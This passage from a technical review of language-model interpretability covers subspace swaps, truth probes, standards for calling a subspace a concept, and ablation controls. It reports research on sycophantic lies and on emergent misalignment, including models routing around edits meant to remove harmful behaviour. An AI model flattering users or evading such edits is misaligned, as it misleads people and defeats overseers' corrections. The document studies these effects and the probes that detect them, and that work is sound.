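3. Swap it between pairs of inputs, and link two inputs if the swap gives the predicted output in both directions. Then search for a large group in which at least 98 percent of the pairs have a link.
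4. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to, from either hand-labelled properties or the model's SAE features.

Finding the largest fully linked group is intractable for large collections, so the method builds groups greedily, starting from each of the ten inputs with the most links.

An experiment with GPT-2 Small shows how this can reveal a correlated variable. The model had to output "true" if $(A \wedge B) \vee C$ holds, where each of the three conditions is true half the time. A subspace at an intermediate layer that was supposed to carry the final output reached an IIA of about 0.78. In the largest group of linked inputs, $A \wedge B$ was always false. The output then equals $C$, so a subspace that carries only $C$ looks like one that carries the output.

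We can check whether this explains the score. If the swap moves only $C$, it gives the predicted output whenever the source's $C$ is true, which is half the time. Otherwise it succeeds only if $A \wedge B$ has the same value in both prompts. $A \wedge B$ is true a quarter of the time, so for random pairs

$$\text{IIA} = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\left(\left(\tfrac34\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac14\right)^2\right) = 0.81$$

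This is close to the observed score. Repeating the procedure with $A \wedge B$ as the hypothesised variable revealed $A$ as a further component. The result also distinguished this computation from $(A \vee C) \wedge (B \vee C)$, which gives the same output for every input.

In a second experiment, Gemma 2 2B received ten short statements, such as "John fills a cup with beer", and a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model uses the statement's position in the list to find the answer. Only 24 percent of the pairs had a link. The well-explained group consisted mainly of questions about the first three statements and the last one, so the model must handle the middle of the list in some other way. IIA was 90 percent on new inputs selected by a classifier that used only the position, and 98 percent on those selected by one that used SAE features.

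High scores within a group still need to be compared with the usual baseline. An MDAS subspace for a city's language in Llama 3.1 8B had an IIA of 14.3 percent on held-out data, but about 98 percent within a group of English-speaking cities and within a group of Spanish-speaking ones. The paper concludes that the subspace separates a few large languages and doesn't represent language in general. The scores may not support even that conclusion, because when both cities are English-speaking, a subspace that did nothing would also pass. A high score within a group supports a hypothesis only if the group contains inputs with different values of the variable.

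### How far truth directions generalise

True sentences differ from false ones in many ways besides truth, so research on truth directions depends heavily on separating truth from its correlates. Rewording is a fairly easy test. Cho and colleagues found that a probe for correct answers still reached an AUC of 0.93 on paraphrases it had not seen in training. Negation is harder, and the result depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on ones like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC on the negated statements was close to 0, meaning the probes almost always ranked false statements above true ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both the original and negated statements.

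An AUC near 0 is more informative than one near 0.5, because the probe must be detecting something closely related to truth. The simplest candidate is whether the city and the country belong together, which matches truth in affirmative sentences and is its opposite in negated ones. At layer 7, a direction that reverses under negation explained about 38 percent of the truth-related variance, and one that doesn't reverse explained about 10 percent. The two explained equal shares at layer 12, and the direction that doesn't reverse dominated in later layers. An earlier study analysed layer 12 and concluded that truth occupies a two-dimensional subspace. Poulis and colleagues think the model was only halfway through the computation at that layer.

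Wording alone can produce such reversals. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trains classifiers that see only short word sequences and compares them with the probes that Marks and Tegmark published. When trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements, the word classifier scored 0.00, the probe on the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 scored 0.07, and the probe on the 70-billion-parameter version scored 0.55. Wording can't explain how the probes transfer to Spanish, however. When trained on both kinds of comparison and tested on Spanish translations, the word classifier scored 0.49, which is chance level, while both probes scored 0.97.

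Truth directions also change with the prompt and the difficulty of the task. When Poulis and colleagues added the question "Is the following correct?" before statements about cities, the truth directions in the early and middle layers became almost perpendicular to the original ones. A probe trained on one-step sums classified facts about cities with an AUC of 0.96 at layer 25, even without the question. But a probe trained on counting two cities in a country scored only 0.57 on the harder task of counting among five, while a probe trained on the five-city task reached 0.82 on it.

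*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) compared different kinds of truth in Llama 3.3 70B. Probes transferred well between definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. Their AUC was only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user, and they did equally badly when the prompt asked the model to play a dishonest person, so that a true statement counted as the lie. In this second case, a probe for literal truth should have been almost entirely backwards, with an AUC near 0, and a probe for honesty should have been right. The score suggests that the probes tracked neither concept cleanly.

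A single direction trained on all these datasets together worked on all of them. Cho and colleagues had also improved transfer by training on several datasets. In an extreme case of failed transfer, their probes trained on one set of questions scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on another dataset, HaluEval, while new probes trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. The two directions were almost perpendicular. Poor transfer between two datasets therefore doesn't rule out a shared direction, because training on one dataset doesn't favor the shared direction over one that works only on that dataset.

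It is less clear whether models use the shared direction. When Ying and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions, most directions learned from a single kind of truth increased its preference for the right answer over a wrong one, by 0.05 in log-probability on average. The general direction reduced that preference by 0.07. They suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of specific ones that is useful for detection but that the model doesn't use. But the effects are small, and the test covered only factual questions, while the general direction also had to separate sycophantic answers from honest ones.

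Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to design labels that correlates of correctness would not predict. They had three small models answer trivia questions and appended "True" or "False" to each answer. The probe had to predict whether the appended word was appropriate, so "True" after a right answer and "False" after a wrong one belong to the same class. The four combinations of right or wrong answer with "True" or "False" were equally common, so neither the length of the answer nor the appended word predicts the class by itself.

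The balanced probes transferred better than ordinary ones in five of six tests on new datasets. On Gemma 2 2B, for example, the ordinary probe scored 0.77 on the training dataset and the balanced one 0.76, but on HaluEval the ordinary probe scored 0.65 and the balanced one 0.74. The two kinds of probe also read different tokens, so the labels may not be the only cause of the difference.

The balancing doesn't fully rule out cues such as answer length when the probe is a neural network, as the best ones here were. If right answers tend to be short, "True" is appropriate after a short answer more often than not. A network can combine length with the appended word and beat chance without detecting whether the answer is correct. A linear probe can't combine them itself, though the model might already have done so. The linear probes' lower scores on HaluEval, up to 0.70, are therefore somewhat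 better evidence of a correctness signal. A direct check would be to train the same network on only the answer's length and the appended word, then compare its score with the original.

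## Deciding whether a subspace counts as a concept

A country subspace can pass every check described so far, and researchers may still disagree about whether the model represents countries in it. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly about what "represents" means. Several authors have proposed explicit standards.

### What the proposed standards require

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) takes three conditions for representation that are widely accepted in the philosophy of cognitive science and turns each into an experiment. A model's activations represent a property if they carry information about it, the model uses that information for its task, and the activations could in principle misrepresent it.

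The information that activations $h$ carry about a property $Z$ is the amount by which they reduce uncertainty about it:

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

A probe's expected loss can't be lower than $H(Z \mid h)$, so subtracting that loss from $H(Z)$ gives a lower bound on the information the activations carry about $Z$. If four languages are equally common, $H(Z)$ is 2 bits, and a probe with an average loss of 0.5 bits shows that the activations carry at least 1.5 bits about the language.

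To test whether a model uses a property, the researcher changes an activation so that every plausible probe for that property becomes less certain, while the predictions of probes for other properties stay about the same. If the model uses the property, its output should then get worse in a way that fits the property. Suppose that after "the man with the children", a model gives "is" a probability of 99 percent and "are" 1 percent. If removing grammatical number makes the two equally likely, the model was probably using it. If the model instead gives "was" a probability of 99 percent, the output has changed but is still almost always singular.

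The third condition concerns errors. In Harding's example, the language model BERT wrongly labels "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical, perhaps because it treats "waltzes" as a verb. Changing the activation so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun should make BERT more likely to label the sentence grammatical.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a test for representation can leave out misrepresentation, because if representation explains only successes and misrepresentation only failures, neither explains anything by itself. Geiger, Harding and Icard raise a different difficulty. A network might compare pairs of objects correctly except for one unequal pair, which it treats as equal. A program that includes this exception would describe the network perfectly, and relative to that program the network would make no error. To call the exception a misrepresentation,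 we have to prefer a simpler program without the exception, even though it fits the network less well.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements for a subspace that supposedly encodes what a model believes. Each is a matter of degree:

- *Accuracy.* The beliefs we read from the subspace are mostly true on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer.
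- *Coherence.* They obey logic and probability, and they don't change when we reword a sentence.
- *Uniformity.* The same way of reading the subspace works across subjects.
- *Use.* The model relies on the subspace, as it would on a belief, when it chooses its output.

Accuracy alone is too weak a test of whether a probe tracks truth, because many other properties coincide with truth on any usable dataset, such as being true and easy to verify online. Herrmann and Levinstein found that probes with over 80 percent accuracy dropped to between 40 and 60 percent once the data included negated sentences. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities given to "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. However, a probe that tracks what most Westerners believe could be about as coherent as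 one that tracks truth.

Testing whether a model uses a subspace is harder for beliefs than for grammar because a belief has no single expected effect on the output. A deceptive model benefits from accurate beliefs as much as an honest one, but may give different answers. The test therefore needs a task with a clear goal, such as saving money. If we push the model's representation of "75 is bigger than 50" towards false and ask whether to buy a $50 or a $75 record player to save money, it should recommend the $75 one.

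Causal abstraction, the theory behind DAS, defines what it means for a network to implement a program. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, extend the theory to cover erasure, sparse autoencoders and steering as well, and treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. The central condition is

$$\tau(\text{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \text{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the network, $\mathcal{H}$ is the program, and $i$ is a change to the network, which $\omega$ translates into a change to the program. The function $\tau$ translates the network's state into values of the program's variables. In the country example, swapping in the subspace from "Paris" must give the same answer as setting the program's country to France, and the same must hold for every other permitted change. The condition doesn't specify which translations to permit, so whether a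 network implements a program depends on which ones are allowed.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, ask what each kind of evidence allows a researcher to claim. Their example is a search for the activations behind a model's refusals:

| Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| activations predict refusal | refusal is decodable at this layer | the model represents refusal here |
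| changing them changes how often the model refuses | this change affects refusal under the tested conditions | this is *the* refusal mechanism, or it will work on new kinds of prompt |
| a particular change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt | the change would have worked in that case | it would work on other prompts |

Even after an intervention, several explanations usually remain that the experiments performed can't distinguish. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet.

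### Removing a subspace to test need

Most of these standards require that the network use the concept, because a network can encode a concept without relying on it. In *Representation Is Not Reliance*, researchers trained an image model on data in which irrelevant visual cues predicted the right answer, then located the patterns that carried those cues. The same patterns were still separable in a model trained without this bias, so both models encoded the cues, although only the first had been trained to exploit them. In further tests, weakening the patterns changed what the model's predictions relied on.

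The direct test of need is to remove the subspace's contents and see whether the model gets worse. There are three common ways to do this:

$$h' = h - R^\top R\,h, \qquad h' = h - R^\top R\,(h - \bar h), \qquad h' = h + R^\top R\,(h_{\text{random}} - h)$$

Zero ablation sets the subspace's coordinates to zero, mean ablation sets them to their average, and resample ablation replaces them with the coordinates from another, randomly chosen prompt. Suppose a one-dimensional country subspace has the value 39 for Austrian cities and 41 for French ones. Setting it to zero moves the activation by about 40, twenty times the difference between the countries, and may disrupt later layers for reasons unrelated to countries. Setting it to the average, 40, erases the distinction and moves the activation by only 1. Resampling gives 39 or 41, which are both normal values, but their combination with the rest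 of the activation may be abnormal.

Erasure methods such as LEACE can also serve as the removal, although later layers may still find the information in a non-linear form.

Removing any subspace does some damage, so the result needs a baseline. Doan and colleagues resampled each learned subspace and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from resampling a random subspace of the same size. For relative polarity (whether two sentences match in being affirmed or negated), resampling the learned subspace lowered accuracy by 50.2 to 64.4 percentage points more than resampling the random one, so the models clearly depend on the learned subspace for this task.

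However, knowing that a model needs a subspace doesn't tell us what the subspace carries. In Qwen3-8B, the subspace learned for the assumption's polarity at the answer token did not carry that variable separately, yet resampling it did 52.8 points more damage than resampling a random subspace. The difference was slightly smaller, 49.8 points, at the end of the claim, where the variable was still identifiable.

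A random subspace of equal size is also an easy baseline to beat. Training favours directions along which prompts differ, so resampling a learned subspace usually changes the activation more than resampling a random one. A stricter control changes the activation by a vector of the same length.

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) included such a control. They compared the sparse autoencoder features that are active when a model answers a question directly with those that are active when it answers after written reasoning. Deleting the shared features from the direct run lowered the probability of the answer considerably, while deleting other active features, matched in number or in total length, had almost no effect. Deleting the most strongly active features had a slightly larger effect than deleting the shared ones.

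The overlap between the features was a poor predictor of how much the answer depended on them. When the overlap was above the median, the effect was only 8 percent more likely to be above the median too. Wang and colleagues also distinguish whether a model depends on a feature, which removing the feature tests, from whether a researcher can merely steer the model with it, which a swap tests.

### How a model can hide a dependence

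If removal does no more damage than the control, the model may not use the subspace, or it may have other ways to get the answer.

When a subspace is removed, a later component may compensate for the loss. In a made-up example, one attention head reads the country subspace and adds 3 to the score for "Austria". A backup head adds nothing while the first head works, but adds 2.5 when the first head's contribution is missing. Removing the subspace therefore lowers the score by only 0.5, although the subspace normally contributes 3. If we repeat the removal while holding the backup head at its normal output, the score falls by the full 3 points. The first experiment measures the effect of removal after compensation, and the second measures what the subspace normally contributes. Both are worth measuring, but researchers have to specify which one they measured.

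The model may also store the country twice. If either copy is enough, the model will still answer correctly when we remove one, and fail only when we remove both. In a transformer, the second copy can easily be at another token. For example, if we erase the country from "nna" in layer 15, attention may already have copied it to "in" in an earlier layer.

Finally, the removal may have been incomplete. Harding requires the change to affect every plausible probe because later layers may read the property in a way that one probe misses. No experiment can check every probe, so Harding suggests training several and treating them as a sample.

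After removing the subspace, the researcher can train a new probe a few layers later. If the probe can decode the country, the model has recovered it from elsewhere. The researcher can then remove the subspace at several tokens and layers together, but has to apply the random control at all the same places because the general damage also adds up. The researcher can also test prompts for which the country is irrelevant. If the model gets worse on those too, the removal has damaged something else.

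A large drop compared with a good control is therefore fairly strong evidence that the model needs the subspace. The absence of a drop, as with the carry plane in Llama, is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

### Removing and adding a persona subspace

Few studies test both removal and addition on a subspace chosen in advance. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tests both for emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow type of bad advice, such as reckless medical tips, may start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Nadaf hypothesized that the model already has directions that represent what kind of person is writing, and that the fine-tuning shifts the model along them.

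To find these directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, Nadaf had the model read the same response twice, once with an introduction describing the speaker as reckless and once with one describing the same speaker as cautious. Because the response was identical, the difference between the activations should reflect only how the speaker was described. Nadaf repeated this in four subject areas and found a four-dimensional subspace in each. On a scale from 0 to 1, any two of these subspaces overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces. Nadaf pre-registered the study and fixed the subspace before fine-tuning any model.

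| Experiment | Harmful answers | Random control |
|---|---|---|
| fine-tuning on bad advice, no intervention | 27.7% | |
| removing the subspace throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| adding the subspace to the original model, in increasing amounts | 0.0, 0.3, 5.6, 19.8, 45.4% | no increase |

Removing the subspace from an already fine-tuned model was much less effective, eliminating 36 percent of the harmful answers (95 percent interval 17 to 52). The random control had almost no effect. So the model needs the subspace to learn the behaviour under this kind of training, but can show much of it without the subspace afterwards. Nadaf leaves open whether the remaining harmful answers come from other routes in the model or whether removal is a weaker intervention at that stage.

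These results are stronger evidence than a successful swap because the subspace came from neither the harmful models nor their outputs, and because both directions of the test had a control. But the control for removal matched only the number of dimensions, and the persona subspace may account for far more of the activation than a random subspace does.

Removing the subspace also eliminated the narrow behaviour the fine-tuning was meant to teach. Nadaf had required in advance that the model keep this behaviour to within 5 points, but its score fell from 0.902 to zero. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the subspace carries a tendency towards harmful answers or a more general ability to portray a bad character. The experiment also covered only one model.

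The study also shows compensation in the weights. Nadaf edited the fine-tuned model so that its layers could no longer write along the subspace. Adding the subspace back restored the harmful behaviour, and the amount required was the same as in the unedited model. About 97 percent of a newly extracted persona subspace lay inside the one the edit had supposedly cleared. Nadaf also cites two studies in which researchers penalised such directions during training and the models learned to produce the behaviour in other ways. A low rate of harmful answers after an edit is thus weak evidence that the edit removed their cause.

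### Whether control is enough

Some researchers count a subspace as a concept if changing it reliably controls the behaviour, including on new inputs. Joshi and colleagues describe a "pragmatic" school of interpretability that measures success by practical results instead of trying to explain what happens inside the model. Its results include steering vectors that can make models refuse requests, and concepts extracted by interpretability methods that have helped chess grandmasters improve. If a subspace lets us correct a model's behaviour wherever we need to, it is hard to see what a further claim about the pathway the model normally uses would add.

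Joshi and colleagues reply that we can't tell from success on the tested prompts when the method will stop working. Whether control is enough also depends on what the subspace is for. Someone who wants to monitor a model needs to know what its activations mean when nobody intervenes. In the swap that joined gender to verb number, the learned coordinate controlled the verb, but someone reading it would have found only the subject's gender, which wouldn't have helped predict which verb the model was about to choose.

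This is also the best argument for requiring evidence of the normal pathway, because "the model represents the country here" is a claim about ordinary runs. *Use and usability* similarly argues that information one brain area holds in a convenient format plays no role in behaviour unless other areas receive it.

The stricter standard is useful but hard to meet in full, because researchers can't observe the normal pathway without intervening either. Removing a subspace also creates unusual activations, and the model may compensate for the removal. The nullspace dispute showed that even the choice of a component's boundaries can affect which pathway looks normal. If a swap fails the whole-activation test or works equally well with arbitrary labels, researchers have a specific reason for doubt, whichever standard they prefer.

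*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* shows that an unrestricted alignment map can match almost any network to any algorithm, so a successful swap is uninformative unless the researcher assumes something about how models encode information. Tests of whether the model needs a subspace also depend on such an assumption. Harding's test requires the removal to affect every *plausible* probe, and the suggested criteria for plausibility are that the probe is linear and no larger than necessary. If later layers read the country through a complicated function, the test can miss it.

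The argument is correct, but assuming linear encoding can still be reasonable, and the assumption can be tested. Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote in 2025 that nobody had found a causal variable with a non-linear encoding in a pretrained large language model. But small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence can store each symbol as a direction and its position as the vector's length along that direction, so no linear subspace separates symbol from position. A researcher who assumes linear encoding should therefore say so, and can support the assumption by showing that the same linear search fails on an untrained model.

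The three views set conditions for different claims, so they conflict less than they seem to. To claim that a subspace is useful for steering the model, researchers need only show that intervening on it controls the model's behavior. To claim that it explains how the model works, they need evidence that the model relies on the subspace and that the intervention acts through a pathway the model normally uses. In either case, they should state what kind of map the search allowed.

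### From tests to wording

The table uses the country example and draws on tests from all stages of the search.

| Criterion | Test | Failing result | What a pass permits one to say |
|---|---|---|---|
| information | train a probe and test it on new cities | it does no better than on control labels | "The country is readable here." |
| control | swap the subspace between new cities | random subspaces, arbitrary labels or an untrained model do about as well | "Swapping this subspace changes the country that the model states." |
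| isolation | repeat the swap on prompts about other attributes | the language or continent changes too | "The swap leaves the other tested attributes alone." |
| identity | use pairs on which rival variables predict different outputs | the results fit a rival | "It carries the country and none of the rivals we tested." |
| need | remove the contents and compare with an equally large random change | no extra damage, even with backups held fixed | "The model needs this subspace for these prompts." |
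| normal pathway | swap the whole activation, and check which directions the effect depends on | the effect needs directions or combinations the model doesn't normally use | "We found no sign that the swap creates its own route." |
| misrepresentation | correct the value on prompts that the model gets wrong | the errors remain | "A wrong value here explains some of the model's errors." |
| uniformity | reuse the subspace, without retraining, on new wordings and subjects | it works only on prompts like the training data | "The result holds across the kinds of prompt we tested." |

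Three subspaces from earlier sections show how the criteria come apart:

- The carry-one subspace controls the answer, but arbitrary shifts worked almost as well and the model hardly needs it, so it is a way to change sums and not evidence of a carry.
- The arithmetic-truth subspace steers answers but carries no readable information about truth, so it should be called a verdict subspace.
- The relative-polarity subspace passes on control and need for matching events, but its name remains open because a decision between true and false would give the same results.

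The arithmetic case also shows why the information test should come before the misrepresentation test, which a verdict subspace could otherwise appear to pass.

Reports could use wording that becomes stronger as the evidence accumulates. For a country subspace in Llama, the steps might be:

1. "A linear probe can read a city's country from this subspace at layer 15, at the last token of the name."
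2. "Swapping the subspace makes the model name the source city's country in 75 percent of cases on new cities, compared with 10 percent for the best baseline."
3. "The swap changes the country and leaves five other attributes unchanged in 90 percent of cases."
4. "The model needs the subspace to name the country on these prompts, and the swap passed our tests for unusual pathways."
5. "Assuming linear encoding, the model represents the country in this subspace on the kinds of prompt we tested."

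The numbers here are invented, but a real report should give such numbers together with the baseline. Even the fifth sentence doesn't justify the name "*the* country subspace", because the model may also represent the country at a different token or layer. "A country subspace" is safer until someone has looked for others.
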